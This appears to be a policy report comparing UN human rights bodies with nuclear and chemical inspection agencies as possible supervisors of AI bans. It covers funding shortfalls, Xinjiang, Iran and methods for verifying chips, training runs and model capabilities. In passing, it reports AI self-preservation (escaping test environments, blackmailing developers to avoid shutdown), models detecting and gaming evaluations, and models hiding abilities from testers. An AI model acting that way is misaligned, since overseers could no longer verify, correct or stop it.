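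In 2025 the committees left 185 individual complaints undecided because they had too few meetings. The Committee against Torture cancelled a session for the first time because of a cash shortage, along with six country reviews and the consideration of 30 complaints. The working group on enforced disappearances had about 8,000 cases waiting that October.

By January 2026, 332 state reports were waiting for committee review. Others are years overdue, and UN staff told the committee chairs in June that the backlog itself discourages governments from reporting, since a report may wait four or five years. If every party reported as the treaties require, the committees would need about 18 years on average to review all the reports with their current meeting time. The chairs had agreed on an eight-year cycle, but even on that schedule, AI surveillance systems would change a great deal between reviews.

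OHCHR's own fact-finding shrank as well. In 2025 it carried out less than half as many monitoring missions as in 2024, lost about 300 jobs, and closed or sharply reduced its presence in 17 countries, including Myanmar and Colombia. The 2026 budget then abolished 117 posts, nearly all of them vacant because of a hiring freeze. Civil society organisations have also been unable to brief the committees by video since January 2024, according to ISHR's *Urgent support needed for the UN Treaty Bodies*, so campaigners who cannot afford to fly to Geneva have to rely on written submissions.

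Staff have moved much of the drafting online, between sessions, but some of the volunteers are close to giving up on such workarounds. In June, one committee member objected that experts with jobs were taking this time from their employers, who were in effect subsidising the UN, and that colleagues in distant time zones were joining at two or five in the morning.

American non-payment accounts for about 95% of the shortfall, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Financial Crisis Threatens to Halt Human Rights Work* (2026). China pays its dues late. It paid for 2024 on 27 December of that year, and because UN rules require the organisation to return money it has not spent by the end of the year, the UN had to give back $300 million in 2026, nearly a tenth of its regular budget. Together, the two countries owe about 42% of that budget.

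Under the present arrangement, either government can slow down a human rights body without winning a vote or even making an argument. A combined AI regime that relied on the existing committees to supervise its bans on certain uses of AI would therefore need its own funding, ideally from a source that neither government controls.

### Which treaties bind the United States and China

The UN counts nine core human rights treaties. A government that signs one without ratifying it takes on little more than a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, so a committee reviews a government only where the table marks it "party".

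| Treaty | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racial discrimination | Party since 1994 | Party since 1981 |
| Civil and political rights (ICCPR) | Party since 1992 | Signed 1998, not a party |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | Signed 1977, not a party | Party since 2001 |
| Discrimination against women | Signed 1980, not a party | Party since 1980 |
| Torture | Party since 1994 | Party since 1988 |
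| Rights of the child | Signed 1995, not a party | Party since 1992 |
| Migrant workers | Not a party | Not a party |
| Rights of persons with disabilities | Signed 2009, not a party | Party since 2008 |
| Enforced disappearance | Not a party | Not a party |
| Individual complaints under any of these | Accepts none | Accepts none |

China has joined twice as many of these treaties as the United States, but not the ICCPR, which matters most for surveillance. The ICCPR applies in Hong Kong and Macao, where it carried over from British and Portuguese rule, but not on the mainland. A UN committee could therefore address a mainland version of Case A only indirectly, through other treaties. The conventions on children and on disability protect the privacy of the people they cover, and the racial discrimination convention would apply if the score singled out an ethnic minority.

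The United States is a party to the ICCPR, so the Human Rights Committee can question it about police use of face recognition. But American and Chinese citizens cannot take a case against their own governments to any of these committees. If a combined AI regime relied on existing human rights procedures to hear complaints, people in both countries would have no way to complain about their governments. The regime would need its own complaints procedure, and both governments would have to accept it.

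### What these bodies have done about AI

Human rights bodies have written much about AI but supervised very little of it. They have gone furthest in interpretation. The UN's child rights committee issued General Comment 25, which explains what the children's convention requires of states online, according to Digital Watch's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) examined governments and companies that buy AI systems without developing them. In June 2026 Irene Khan, the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned the Human Rights Council about AI, digital surveillance and the concentration of power, according to a summary by GICJ (2026), a Geneva organisation.

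OHCHR's study of 18 June 2026 is the most substantial of these texts. It responded to *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), a resolution that the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote. The study rests on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* traces how OHCHR builds the argument from old disputes between states, such as the Trail Smelter arbitration over fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States, and then borrows a stricter standard from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In May 2025, that court required states to assess climate risks in advance, with independent monitoring and the best available science.

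This has two consequences for AI. First, researchers have already documented bias and errors in AI systems, so a government that deploys one cannot claim it was unaware of these risks. Second, a state may have to do without a system for policing, welfare, migration or military use if nobody can adequately assess or reduce its risks. García Salamanca reads this as shifting the burden of proof to the government, which must show that deployment is safe before anyone has to show harm. OHCHR has thus come close to a rights-based use ban by interpreting existing law.

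In the study, OHCHR also calls for public registries of the AI systems that governments use, and a right to challenge decisions made with their help, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. In Case A, a registry would have told residents about the score before it stopped them at the station. The office also wants states to give oversight bodies enough money and powers, and to stop companies from blocking court cases with excessive claims of trade secrecy, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre noted. But it proposes no binding way to check whether states comply. It invites them to use its advisory services, which would do little if a government doesn't want advice.

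### Türk's September statements

Opening the Council's session on 7 September 2026, Türk went beyond the subjects human rights officials usually address and said he shared the fears of people in the industry that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He considered an AI too powerful if it escapes its test environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. According to the transcript in UN Geneva's *HRC63* (2026), he called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety, independent verification, and agreed red lines among the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains. In the same passage he raised AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment, and he later raised digital surveillance, naming Angola, Myanmar and Serbia.

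Türk followed this on 14 September with an open letter to governments and AI developers. Two days earlier, Amodei had called on companies to slow the development of the most advanced models, a proposal Türk welcomed but considered insufficient. He wrote that governments hosting frontier companies should verify what the companies' models can do and make the companies report serious incidents and assess human rights impacts, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). He asked the United States and China in particular to align their rules so that neither gained by having laxer ones. The Straits Times' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* quoted his appeal for states and companies to work through multilateral forums on rules for frontier models "grounded in international human rights law".

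These statements include both kinds of prohibition under one legal heading. For Türk, AI's risks and the rules for it should be judged mainly by their effect on human rights, and a catastrophe would violate the right to life on a vast scale. That is a coherent basis for a combined regime, but it leaves mostly open who would do the checking. In his speech he asked for verification without naming a verifier, and he has never had staff who could examine a frontier model. The loss of 300 jobs makes it less likely that he could hire any.

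### The Council's October resolution

Governments on the Council were more cautious than Türk. In October 2026 they adopted by consensus a resolution on the implications of AI for human rights. Egypt and Bangladesh led the drafting, and an Egyptian news report, Sada El-Balad's *مصر تقود مبادرة لاعتماد أول قرار بمجلس حقوق الإنسان حول الذكاء الاصطناعي*, described the resolution as the Council's first to deal with the subject as a whole. Its priorities include the right to development, decent work, linguistic diversity and technology transfer on agreed terms. It provides for a Council meeting on human rights, AI and the gap in countries' capacities, and for a report on the discussion.

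Civil society groups welcomed the text's treatment of economic and social rights and of AI's environmental harm, but regretted that it deals inadequately with AI-enabled surveillance and the rights to assembly and association, ISHR reported. Seeking consensus weakens a text most on surveillance, because Council members include governments that use it heavily, and a single objection can end a consensus even though it could not defeat a majority. Consensus was already strained in July 2023, when the Council adopted a resolution on transparency in AI. China and India let it pass but dissociated themselves from it, according to *UN Adopts AI Transparency Resolution Co-Presented by Morocco* (Ntungwabona, 2023).

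The 2026 text may still be useful. Many developing countries care more about access to AI than about limits on it, and a supervisor that offered them nothing would struggle to win their votes. But a meeting and a report are a very small step towards enforcing use bans.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, has an AI convention that needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states. It is still four short. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

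If the convention takes effect, each party will report to the Conference of the Parties within two years and at intervals afterwards. The Conference can interpret the text, help parties settle disputes and hold public hearings, but it will have no inspectors and no procedure for individual complaints. The convention leaves most supervision to independent domestic bodies that each party must set up or designate.

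Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. This gives the government in Case A a reason to reclassify its travel score as a national security activity. The convention also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet made available for use, which probably exempts the model in Case B.

The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the same organisation but applies a different treaty, has more power because its judgments bind the states concerned. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned a man whom Moscow police traced after he rode the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. He could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The court concluded that they had used it, because they had found him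 quickly and the government did not deny using the technology. It ruled that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression. A court can therefore judge some AI surveillance without seeing any software, by treating a government's failure to deny using it as evidence. Russia had by then left the treaty that the court enforces, which limited what the judgment could achieve.

### The Xinjiang test

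The usual argument for having human rights bodies supervise use bans is that they have the standing to judge governments. China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in its Xinjiang region is a hard test of that argument, and it partly involved automated surveillance. Police there used a data platform that collected information on residents and flagged people for investigation. Outside researchers obtained one of the platform's apps and reverse-engineered it in 2019.

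OHCHR began asking for free access to Xinjiang in 2018 and never got it. Michelle Bachelet, then the High Commissioner, visited briefly in May 2022 but said the visit was not an investigation. Her office published its assessment on 31 August, minutes before her term ended. The assessment drew on Chinese laws, official documents and statistics, satellite images, and interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detained or worked in the region's camps. It concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and others might constitute "international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". China rejected the assessment as disinformation.

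Several Western governments then asked the Human Rights Council only for a debate on the assessment, not for an investigation or a condemnation. On 6 October 2022 the Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar voted with China. So did Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which four years later were among the first to sign the call for control of frontier AI.

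OHCHR published its finding although a permanent member of the Security Council had lobbied to suppress it. OHCHR's methods were open enough for critics to examine, but it took too long, and without access it could write only "may" where an investigator on the ground might have reached a firmer conclusion. The Human Rights Council voted not to debate the finding. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard of institutional integrity, that vote damaged the Council, which had replaced the Commission on Human Rights partly to stop governments from being shielded in this way. The Sudan vote is some evidence that the Council can still act against weaker governments, but an AI supervisor would need to act against the strongest. The supervisor's findings should be public, and follow-up should start automatically, before any political body votes.

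Defenders of the system reply that findings matter even when governments vote them down. Human Rights Watch argues that independent investigators' reports contribute to court cases and targeted sanctions, and that the work of UN experts has freed people from arbitrary detention and led to the repeal of bad laws. The assessment on Xinjiang has had real but modest effects. Within weeks of the vote, 50 states cited it in a joint statement at the General Assembly, and in November 2022 the racial discrimination committee drew on it when urging China to release everyone arbitrarily detained there. The measure with the most economic force, an American law that presumes goods from Xinjiang are made with forced labour, dates from December 2021, so it did not result from the assessment. In the 7 September 2026 speech in which he asked for red lines on AI, Türk was still urging China to follow his office's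 recommendations on Xinjiang.

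## What can technical inspection agencies do?

IAEA inspectors have a legal right of entry that OHCHR never had in Xinjiang. A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must sign an agreement accepting safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. At the end of 2025, 182 states had such an agreement in force, according to Sada El-Balad. But the inspectors' powers are narrower than calls for an "IAEA for AI" tend to suggest. They spend much of their time checking governments' own records, and other governments decide what to do about a breach.

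### How the IAEA reaches a finding

The state first declares to the IAEA its nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it, then reports changes every month.

The agency then audits the accounts. Plant operators take stock about once a year, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

The gap between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely zero, because every scale and chemical analysis has some error, so inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than error can explain. When the material is in whole fuel assemblies, they can count them. Accounting is much harder at a plant that dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, where an error of only 1% comes to 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth by the IAEA's measure. At such plants the IAEA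 therefore takes stock more often and also relies on seals, cameras and automatic monitors.

The IAEA's yardstick is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which somebody might make one bomb, allowing for waste. The agency also has a timeliness goal, the period within which it aims to detect that a significant quantity has gone missing. This period is shorter for materials that need less work before they can go into a weapon.

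| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so the 8 kg figure is not especially cautious. But the figure has lasted for decades because the physics of fission does not change, whereas a threshold for AI training could not last that long.

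Inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation, check seals and review camera footage. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories search for particles too small to see. This environmental sampling can reveal work that a state has tried to hide. In 2003 it detected highly enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop that the operators had renovated before letting inspectors take samples. Inspectors still had to work out where the uranium came from. Iran said it came from second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the agency later found that the evidence mostly supported this.

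The IAEA uses the same method to decide how closely to inspect each state, but two states with identical agreements can receive very different numbers of visits. Its staff work out the routes by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material and estimate how long each would take, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). They give the most attention to routes that would take two years or less and to those that involve the most sensitive material.

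Each year the secretariat draws conclusions about states, some stronger than others. For 2025 it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 95, according to Sada El-Balad, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. It drew no conclusion about 11 states with little or no nuclear activity, because they still use an old form of agreement that suspends the agency's right to inspect.

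If something looks wrong, the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports it to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The Board decides by majority vote whether the state has broken its agreement, and can then report the state to the Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme partly at a site they had been visiting for years. They had checked the declared material correctly but missed the undeclared work. In 1997 the IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors access to more places. States that join it must also report on uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material.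 Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can draw its strongest annual conclusion only about states with an Additional Protocol in force, because without one it cannot say much about undeclared work. According to the IAEA, 144 states had a protocol in force as of June 2025, and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not.

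### How the OPCW works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW enforces, bans a whole class of weapon for all 193 members. Each had to declare any chemical weapons it possessed and destroy them while inspectors watched. Eight states declared stockpiles, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

Routine inspections now mostly take place at commercial chemical plants. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Companies report to their own governments if they make or use more than a set amount, and governments pass the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit a selection of plants, most with one to five days' notice, to check that the declarations match what they see.

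The strongest power is the OPCW's challenge inspection. Any member state can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state cannot refuse. The Executive Council of 41 member states can block a request only by a three-quarters majority. Inspectors may arrive within 12 hours of notification (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*), although the host can shroud equipment unrelated to the accusation.

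No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, which a government can demand when it suspects another of breaking the treaty. A government that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, invites a similar demand in return, and helps its opponent claim innocence if the inspectors find nothing. Congress also weakened the power in advance by letting the American president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. Governments would probably be just as reluctant to use an AI treaty that allowed inspections only after an accusation, so a supervisor needs routine or random inspections that don't require one.

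### What inspection costs

| | IAEA safeguards | OPCW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual budget | About €172 million (2026) | A little over €80 million |
| Inspectors | Roughly 300 | Somewhat more than 100 |
| Inspections | Nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 sites (2025) | 241 visits to industry a year before the pandemic |

The IAEA figure is the safeguards part of the agency's €442.1 million regular budget (IAEA, *Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026*; IAEA, *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027*). Nuclear inspection worldwide thus costs about as much as OHCHR's regular budget. Grossi told the Security Council that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

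Late payment affects technical agencies too. The EU expressed strong concern that members still owed €124.2 million of the IAEA's regular budget for 2025, nearly a third of the total. The IAEA has not had to cancel core work as the human rights committees have, but an AI inspectorate funded by the same states would face the same risk.

### Where the inspectors' powers end

Inspectors depend on states' consent, even where states are legally bound to admit them. The IAEA's Statute requires it to respect states' sovereign rights, and it cannot force entry. Any party may also leave the NPT at 90 days' notice. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty with a similar exit clause would be weaker, because a developer could train a dangerous model in much less time than North Korea needed to build a bomb.

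Inspection agencies also depend on information from others to find undeclared activity. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the IAEA learned of a reactor in Syria from American intelligence in 2008, after Israel had bombed it. In Case B, the first hint of the undeclared training run would probably also come from an employee or a foreign government. Governments with their own interests may also supply bad information. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic and that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. These independent findings turned out to be right, but the United States and its allies still invaded Iraq within two weeks.

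The two-tier structure of the NPT would cause the most trouble if negotiators copied it for AI. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to offer for safeguards, and the IAEA's annual conclusion about them covers only the sites it selects from that offer. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular items. An AI agreement with the same exemptions would leave out the countries where companies train the most capable models. The chemical weapons convention is a better precedent, since the United States and Russia destroyed their stockpiles in front of international inspectors.

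### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Grossi reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, which had been part of a structured programme until the early 2000s, according to UN News (2025). On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iranian officials have blamed the agency for giving Israel a justification for the attack, according to TRT World's *IAEA*. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, as UN News reported, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

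Some inspectors returned. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo that September, and by November inspectors had made about a dozen visits, but none to Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, which the United States had bombed. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that Iran had since admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr power station.

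The IAEA can specify what it has lost track of in Iran. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In February 2026 the IAEA reminded its Board that it aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month, but it has not been able to verify this stock for nearly eighteen months. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. As Libnanews pointed out, none of this proves that Iran has diverted anything.

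Iran's reasons are partly about inspection itself. In a November 2026 note to the Board, Iran's mission in Vienna argued that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably see what inspectors learned and might use it to plan further strikes. It added that the safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime. On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the IAEA must condemn the attacks before it could demand access, according to JNS's *Iran*. The fear of helping an attacker is reasonable after two bombing campaigns. But in a statement published by the British foreign ministry, FCDO's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied that Iran receives inspectors whenever it wants to. Leading AI companies would have a milder form of this fear, because a list of their data centres and security measures would help a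 saboteur or a thief.

The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2006 the same kind of referral led to a series of sanctions because no permanent member used its veto.

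Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal, which lifted those sanctions, had tried to get round the veto. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

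Russia and China dispute that the snapback was valid and have obstructed the bodies meant to enforce the sanctions. The Council's Iran committee still had no chair in September 2026, and on the 17th the two countries vetoed a one-year extension of the panel of experts meant to report violations, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). An AI treaty could copy the snapback, but it would also need to protect its monitoring and staff from vetoes.

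### What an AI inspectorate would check

Scholars disagree about how useful the nuclear comparison is. Critics point out that AI is a general-purpose digital technology that is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts still disagree about the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that many use the comparison for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike, such as learning which arrangements fail. One lesson in those works comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and China could easily see an American-led inspectorate the same way.

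An inspectorate for catastrophic-risk prohibitions would have to check computer hardware, training runs and finished models, and investigate accidents. The methods for these four tasks are at very different stages of development.

| Object | Method | State of the method in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | Registers of chips, counts on site, satellite images, electricity records | Ordinary auditing, if the site is large |
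| Training runs | Developers' logs, recomputed samples, records kept by the chips | Mostly research proposals |
| Models | Tests for dangerous abilities, up to full access to the weights | In use, mostly by voluntary agreement |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports, interviews with staff, comparison with victims' accounts | A few laws, mostly untested |

Hardware is the part of AI most comparable to uranium. A few companies design and manufacture nearly all advanced chips, so an inspectorate could register the chips at the factory. It could then compare the register with the chips in each declared data centre, much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material from one plant to the next.

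Whether counting chips works depends on where an agreement sets the limit on training. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the lower rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200 chips running for three months, and an inspector with a register of chips would be very unlikely to miss that many. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would ban training, takes about 320 chips for the same period. Those would fit in an ordinary office building and use less than a megawatt of power, and newer chips would need even less room. A strict limit would therefore require much tighter control of chips than a loose one.

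Counting chips does not show what they are computing, but in 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep full training records. Inspectors would pick chips at random, repeat short stretches of the recorded work and see whether the fingerprints matched. If 1% of a company's chips were doing hidden work, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The scheme needs chips that resist tampering, and it cannot catch unregistered chips, which there might be in Case B.

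The nuclear precedent for reporting incidents is fairly strong. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states agreed to notify one another and the IAEA of accidents whose radiation could cross borders, and the agency runs a centre that passes on warnings and requests for help. In AI, a Californian law already requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). An international centre that collected such reports would learn only what companies noticed and chose to disclose.

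### Can anyone weigh a capability?

Rost raises the most serious objection to copying the IAEA. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb, but Rost argues that an inspector testing an AI model's abilities must be as capable as the model. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Unlike uranium, the model may also interfere with the measurement. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised with up to 80% accuracy that they were being tested, and reports that they change their behaviour when they do.

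Proponents of compute limits reply that the inspectorate need not measure capability. If the rule forbids large training runs, inspectors only have to count chips and check logs, and if they count correctly, neither the company's engineers nor its models can fool them. This works for large runs, but it misses a developer who gets a dangerous model out of a modest run, which better algorithms make easier every year.

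The second reply is that the British and American institutes already test models, as do non-profit evaluators such as METR, based in California. Britain's institute publishes its testing software, so other countries can run the same tests. Rost gives that institute the lowest rating, "failing", on the power to correct or stop an AI system. This is mainly because it has no legal power to make companies hand over a model or delay its release. A treaty could grant that power without any advance in testing.

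Some tests also do not need an examiner as capable as the model. With access to the weights, testers can retrain a copy to perform as well as it can on a task, then mark its answers against a key, even if they could not do the task themselves. This is harder when nobody knows how to mark the task, or when a model hides an ability so well that retraining does not bring it out. Those cases will probably become more common as models improve, so Rost's objection is likely to get stronger.

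But the IAEA does not prove the absence of undeclared activity either. It tells its Board how much it could establish, and for 95 states in 2025 it could not rule out such activity. An AI inspectorate could use a similar scale, with separate findings for models that testers had examined fully and models they had been unable to assess. The treaty would also have to specify what happens after an inconclusive result. Iran has had the benefit of the doubt for almost eighteen months, because the agency's inability to verify has led to votes but few new consequences. For a frontier model, the safer rule would be that nobody may release it or continue training it until the inspectors can reach a conclusion.

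### Do technical agencies lack legitimacy?

If legitimacy came from the consent of governments, the technical agencies would have more than the human rights committees. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, about twenty more than the ICCPR. China has joined both the convention and the NPT but has not ratified the ICCPR.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires more than consent, and the IAEA does well on two of its criteria. The agency's inspectors produce information that governments could not otherwise trust, a clear comparative benefit. Its refusal in 2003 to endorse the American case against Iraq, even though the United States was its largest funder, is strong evidence of integrity.

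The IAEA does worse on equal treatment. In October 2026 Iran's mission complained that the agency scrutinises Iran while Israel has no comprehensive safeguards, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges end to double standards in IAEA’s implementation of its statute*. Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, but Arab governments have made the same complaint for decades. The fault lies more in the NPT than in the inspectors, because the IAEA cannot impose comprehensive safeguards on a state that never joined the treaty. Rost, who did the ratings alone and invites others to check them, calls the IAEA's legitimacy "adequate" but its protection against domination by powerful states "strained", which seems about right.

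The agencies are also less open than the human rights committees. The IAEA gives its detailed country reports to member states in confidence, and the public often learns of them through leaks, as happened with the November 2026 report on Iran. Some of this secrecy protects designs that could help a bomb-maker, but keeping the overall findings secret is harder to justify.

Neither agency has a formal procedure for complaints from individuals. For catastrophic-risk prohibitions, this matters mainly to employees. The engineer who knows about the hidden training run in Case B, for example, would need a safe way to report it to the inspectors and protection from dismissal afterwards.

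## Why do states accept weapons inspectors more readily than human rights inspectors?

China admits OPCW inspectors to its chemical plants, but it never gave OHCHR free access to Xinjiang. If this difference arose only from how diplomats drafted the treaties, the negotiators of a combined AI regime could give the same inspectors both jobs. But if it follows from what governments want, many governments would reject such a treaty, or sign it and obstruct the human rights inspections.

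### The reciprocity argument

*Trust but Verify*, by the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott (1993), examined how the major arms control treaties of the previous thirty years produce information. Abbott hypothesized that states design agreements to fit their strategic situation. He distinguished verification, in which each state tries to find out for itself what the others are doing, from assurance, in which each state collects and hands over information about itself. A government's report to the Human Rights Committee is a form of assurance.

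Abbott's evidence came from arms control. Extending his hypothesis to human rights gives an argument from reciprocity:

1. When a state gives up a weapon, a rival that secretly keeps the weapon can threaten it.
2. The state therefore needs to know whether its rivals are complying, and often cannot find out from outside.
3. Rivals will open their sites only if the state opens its own, so it pays for inspection with its own openness.
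4. When a state stops abusing its own residents, a neighbour that carries on abusing its residents does not endanger it.
5. The state would therefore gain little from inspecting that neighbour, but would bear the full cost of admitting inspectors itself.

The argument depends most on the fourth step, and there is good evidence for it. Most human rights treaties let governments formally challenge one another, but governments almost never do, according to Andrew Moravcsik in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000). Some governments care how others treat their people, and the United States has long published annual reports on other countries' records. But a government that votes to have others inspected is also voting to be inspected itself, as Xinyuan Dai pointed out in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002). Most governments seem to fear being inspected more than they want information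 about others.

The argument describes a tendency, and states have departed from it, most clearly by admitting European and UN torture inspectors to their prisons.

### Who notices a breach

Dai's article explains why some treaties have strong central monitoring while others leave monitoring to victims and campaigners. The choice depends on whether the victims' own government wants to protect them and whether the victims can easily tell that a breach has happened and who committed it.

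| | Victims can easily detect the breach | Victims cannot easily detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their government wants to protect them | Victims and governments monitor (trade) | The treaty organisation monitors (nuclear weapons) |
| Their government does not | Victims and campaigners monitor (human rights) | Campaigners monitor (much of environmental law) |

A secret bomb programme threatens other states. They want protection but would notice nothing until the first test, so they fund the IAEA. In trade, an exporter quickly notices a foreign barrier and asks its government to take the case to the World Trade Organization. Victims of human rights abuse usually know what happened to them and who did it, but the government that should speak for them is the one that abused them.

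Dai sees getting the information out as the hard part of monitoring human rights. In 1987 two Nigerian lawyers founded an organisation to do this. Its staff and volunteers visited 65 prisons, and their report brought in international groups. When Japan submitted its second report to the Human Rights Committee that year, twelve Japanese organisations had obtained it in advance and published counter-reports.

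Dai's scheme assumes that people know when somebody has violated their rights, and AI makes this less likely. The residents in Case A know that they cannot travel, but not that a score is the reason. People whom the cameras scan without visible consequence do not know that it happened. This moves covert AI surveillance from the bottom left of the table to the bottom right, where campaigners have to do the monitoring without much help from victims or governments. Supervising it would take more technical inspection than older rights duties do, yet governments would have no more reason to allow it.

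### Why some governments bind themselves

If states gain so little from one another's respect for rights, it is puzzling that they created the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind them. To explain this, Moravcsik studied the negotiations of 1949 and 1950 that produced the European Convention on Human Rights. He found that new democracies were the main supporters of binding enforcement, while established democracies, including Britain, sided with dictatorships against it.

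Moravcsik concluded that governments were protecting themselves against their own successors. A new democracy that fears a return to dictatorship can "lock in" its institutions by giving an outside court power over future governments. It will do so when reducing uncertainty about its political future is worth more to it than the control it gives up over its own affairs. An established democracy has less to gain because it has less reason to fear dictatorship.

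This motive could be strong for AI surveillance, because a government that builds a network of cameras and a database of faces leaves both to the next one. A country that has recently emerged from authoritarian rule might therefore accept outside supervision of its bans on certain uses of AI, even if its neighbours refused.

The evidence for lock-in is weaker outside Europe. In *Why Commit?*, Beth Simmons used worldwide data on six core UN human rights treaties and found little sign of it, though she still considered it a persuasive account of how the European system began. Her strongest evidence was for external socialisation, in which governments commit under the influence of what others do. A few volunteers could therefore lead other states to join, but those that follow may accept the promises and resist the checks.

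### Rivals often refuse inspectors too

The reciprocity argument explains why states might want weapons inspectors, but states often make arms control agreements without them. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) classifies 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four groups. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

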